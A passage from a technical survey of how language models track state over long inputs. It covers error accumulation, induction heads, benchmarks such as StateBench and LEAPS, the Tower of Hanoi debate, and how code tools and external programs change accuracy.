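Errors also accumulate, as in exact-match scoring, and accumulate faster if the error rate rises along the chain. With a steady error rate of 1 percent per step, 75 percent of 29-step chains have no errors. If the rate rises to 10 percent after step 11, only 13 percent do. Liang, Jin and Pan examined runs of the first model and found no lasting recovery after a first error. That model overwrites the old item at each step, so it has no correct copy to return to. The second model keeps earlier items, but by then they are no longer fresh enough for it to repeat the step.

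## What large pretrained models do on longer inputs

Researchers choose the training length when they train a small model, but they rarely know it for a given rule in a large language model, because nobody has recorded how long the sums, lists and swaps in its training text were. If such a model can track 50 swaps but not 500, its training text may not have included a sequence of 500. The model may also have run out of space for its answer or misinterpreted the wording, or it may have no rule that works for 500 swaps. The most informative studies change one of these conditions while keeping the problem the same.

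Cem Anil and colleagues published an early study of how pretrained models handle longer inputs in 2022. When they fine-tuned the models on short problems, larger models did no better than smaller ones on longer problems. Prompts with worked examples that spelled out each step helped much more.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, might remove limits that small models have. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on copying and retrieval. In the retrieval tasks, the model received a string of letters and digits followed by a query symbol, and had to return the symbol just before or just after an occurrence of the query symbol in the string. For example, in k 4 m 4 p, m follows the first 4 and p follows the last. C-RASP, the language of counts and comparisons, has a program for these tasks if the query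 symbol occurs only once in the string or the task concerns its first occurrence. It has no program for the last occurrence, which amounts to last-write retrieval. In the theory, it makes no difference whether the model must return the symbol before or after the query symbol.

Given a string of 10 to 50 symbols and a query symbol, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were better at returning the symbol after the query than the one before it, with every prompt and length tested. They did badly when the query occurred more than once, even on the first occurrence. But they copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, which no C-RASP program can do for strings of every length.

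Veitsman and colleagues think the difference between "before" and "after" comes from pretraining, which trains models to predict the next token and so strengthens induction heads. When they disabled these heads, models could no longer copy forwards but could still copy backwards. Disabling the heads that look up the preceding token had the opposite effect.

The models made mistakes when copying longer inputs, which were scrambled Lorem ipsum paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Almost every mistake began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph, as expected if an induction head matches too little text. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly.

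Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It stayed perfectly accurate on every task that has a C-RASP program, and the advantage of "after" over "before" largely disappeared. Accuracy fell on retrieving from the last occurrence and on copying with repeats, so pretraining had not removed these limits in this model. The model was small by current standards, though, and the researchers leave open whether the limits matter for models whose pretraining already includes very long inputs.

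### Answers without written steps

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models the starting scores of three people and a list of changes, such as "Leo loses 2 points", then asked for one person's final score. The models had to answer with a single number in at most 16 tokens and without a reasoning mode, so they had almost no room to write steps. They got 84.9 percent of single-step sums right, 44.4 percent of lists with three changes and 0.8 percent of lists with 100.

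The 16-token limit accounts for some of these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit it on all 200 lists, including the 60 with fewer than ten changes. When Hou and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens and took the last number in each reply as the answer, Claude got all 60 of those shorter lists right. But the limit explains little of the result at 100 changes, where only 47 of the 360 replies hit it and 326 contained exactly one number, which was wrong.

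A lack of layers doesn't obviously explain the result either. A person's final score is their starting score plus every change to it, so the order of the changes doesn't matter. With 100 changes on the list, the model typically had to add about 45 small numbers, which a constant-depth circuit can do.

On lists of three to seven changes, asking for written steps and allowing 512 tokens raised accuracy from 31.7 to 88.0 percent, and all 18 models improved. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) may explain why pretrained models need the steps. It reports that these models collect the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up a state from token to token or from layer to layer. They therefore have to combine all the changes at the last token.

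In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Jeonghoon Lee found that written steps had an even larger effect on the S5 word problem. Without visible reasoning, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters combined two rearrangements correctly in 3 of 100 tests. It usually repeated the latest rearrangement instead. Combining two rearrangements takes a single lookup, so the depth limit cannot explain these failures.

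When it wrote out its steps, the same model was right in 96 of 100 tests with two rearrangements and in every test with 8, 16 or 32. With 64, its final arrangement was correct in 24 of 25 tests. It got every step right in 6 of 8 tests with 128 rearrangements, but in only 1 of 4 with 256. No run reached the output limit. The samples at the greatest lengths are tiny, but the results are consistent with a model that has learned the rule and applies it less reliably over a long trace.

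### Current models on long lists of updates

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tested pretrained models on its four-level benchmark, StateBench, without training them on the task. Two 7-billion-parameter models, one a Transformer and the other a hybrid with recurrent layers, did well on values written only once and got about 90 percent right on overwritten values. They did no better than guessing on swaps at any length.

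Models did much better when the updates looked like sentences from RULER, a widely used test of long inputs, than when the same updates described spreadsheet cells. On write-once values, some smaller models were nearly perfect in the RULER format but near chance in the spreadsheet format. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule.

On StateBench, four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final values of variables after a series of assignments. All four did well when variables were assigned once or overwritten. When variables were swapped or updated from their own previous values, accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input, or several hundred to a few thousand assignments at roughly 15 to 25 tokens each.

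Lee repeated part of this test with a limit of 16,384 output tokens and recorded which replies reached it. Each row of the table covers 30 problems.

| Model, task and input length | Correct | Hit the output limit | Correct among finished replies | Correct when allowed to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-updates, 32K | 17 | 13 | 17 of 17 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, swaps, 32K | 4 | 24 | 3 of 6 | 30 |
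| GPT-6 Sol, self-updates, 32K | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swaps, 32K | 0 | 4 | 0 of 26 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-updates, 16K | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swaps, 16K | 2 | 0 | 2 of 30 | 24 |

(One of Opus's four correct answers on swaps came from a reply that hit the limit after giving the answer.)

All of Opus's failures on self-updates came from reaching the output limit. The two GPT-6 models usually finished their answers but got them wrong, and neither answered more than 4 of 30 correctly even with four times the output limit and a high reasoning setting. A low score on StateBench can therefore mean either that a model reached the output limit or that it tracked the values incorrectly.

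Some models can follow very long sequences in a simpler format. Lee wrote documents in which five people in five rooms swap places up to 1,000 times, one swap per line. The models had to solve this S5 word problem without code or other tools. For each model, the table shows how many of five documents with 1,000 swaps it got entirely right.

| Model | Documents correct, of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 each |
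| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 | 4 each |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0 each |

In one document everyone happened to end where they started, so always answering "nobody moved" would score 1. With five documents per model, the difference between 4 and 5 means little, but the difference between 5 and 0 is hard to attribute to chance. Nemotron reached its output limit on every document. Terra, Luna and Qwen got fewer people right on average than they would have by always answering "nobody moved".

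The successful models generated many reasoning tokens. Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at both lengths, which is consistent with working through the list one swap at a time.

StateBench is harder because it has up to 16 variables and each swap takes three assignments with a temporary variable. The model versions and reasoning settings also differed, so success on the room documents doesn't contradict failure on StateBench.

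In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, with tasks such as following balls under swapped cups, counting coins in changing piles and tracking buy and sell orders in a market. At 512,000 tokens, five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect at finding facts in the text. On the cup, coin and order tasks, they often did no better than simple strategies such as random guessing.

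These models had little room to reason. Yen and colleagues told them not to use code and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra output tokens. Sonnet 5.5 used 28 tokens per swap on the longest room documents, and at that rate 16,000 tokens cover fewer than 600 swaps. One Qwen model ran out of tokens at the 817th swap of a 128,000-token input. In a separate test on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 did not improve results. This shows that the models found no shorter way to the answer, but not that reasoning at full length would fail, because 32,000 tokens is at most half the length of those inputs.

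### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about such failures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose answer gets much longer as disks are added, even though the question stays short. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to help, by moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

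Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. On every puzzle, each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were mostly using far less than their 64,000-token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

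Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the results reflected the design of the experiments. One objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the same limit. Lawsen is right about this error, but it did not cause the collapse, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

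Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room or cut their answers short. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the full list takes about 2,600 tokens for 8 disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. A limit of 64,000 tokens rules out 13 disks, but most models failed before reaching 9, as Lawsen acknowledges. In some transcripts, models wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Neither explanation can account for wrong moves early in the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks.

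When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in nearly all of a small number of trials. This shows that a model knows the algorithm, or at least remembers a standard programming exercise, but not that it can carry out the algorithm's 32,767 moves itself. Since supplying the algorithm had not helped, the two experiments together suggest that the models' main difficulty was carrying it out.

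Later papers found similar limits on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 can solve it only up to about seven or eight disks when they must write the whole solution at once. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the number of disks at ten, labeled them randomly so that models could not recite a memorized solution, and varied how many moves the model had to write. Accuracy collapsed similarly as the number of moves grew. The paper attributes this to the accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

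However, a fixed chance of error at each move would produce a gentler decline. At the same error rate per move, a model that solves the five-disk puzzle 98 percent of the time would solve the nine-disk puzzle about 72 percent of the time. The models' moves must have become less reliable on bigger puzzles, unless the models stopped before finishing.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again describes a sharp collapse in performance once the Tower of Hanoi solution becomes too long. Lee's room documents give some idea of what the models of late 2026 can do. Three models followed all thousand swaps in every document, about as many steps as the ten-disk solution takes. Following the swaps is easier than solving the puzzle in one respect, because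 the document states each swap and the model doesn't have to work out the next move.

### What tools change

A model that can run code can write a program to apply a rule hundreds of times instead of applying it itself. In Lee's StateBench test, the GPT-6 models went from at most 2 correct answers out of 30 to between 24 and 27 when they could do this.

Lee's method, developed at the company Attractor Dynamics, uses the model only to read. For the room documents, the model receives 50 lines at a time and lists who swapped with whom, and a small program outside the model applies the swaps in order. Terra, Luna, Qwen and Nemotron had solved none of the five 1,000-swap documents alone, but each solved all five with this method. They could therefore read every swap correctly but could not reliably combine the swaps themselves. The method also cut Sonnet 5.5's median time per document from 136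 seconds to 10.

The outside program makes no mistakes, but it can't correct the model's mistakes. In another of Lee's experiments, on sequences of 43,687 rearrangements, a single misreading at the 278th made every later state wrong.

Text with a fixed format doesn't require a language model. A simple pattern-matching program also solved all of Lee's room documents, in under a millisecond each. Extracting changes from free conversation is harder, and there the method can lower accuracy. On 150 questions about facts that changed during long chats, GPT-6.1 Terra answered 94.7 percent correctly alone and 86.0 percent with the outside program.

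Splitting the work into small pieces can also help when no code supplies the answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system uses several separate model calls for each move and chooses the move by vote, so that one call's mistake does not carry over to the next move.

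Despite these failures, AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such work can involve far more steps than a list of swaps, but a model can usually run its code or check a proof, then fix any errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* discusses the related objection that large real-world tasks may tolerate a few errors.

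When a model tracks a list of swaps, almost any mistake makes the final arrangement wrong. Leaving out any one swap always changes the arrangement, and no later swap reveals the mistake. Mistakes matter less when values are overwritten, because each new value replaces whatever the model had wrong before. Overwriting is also one of the kinds of update that current models track well.
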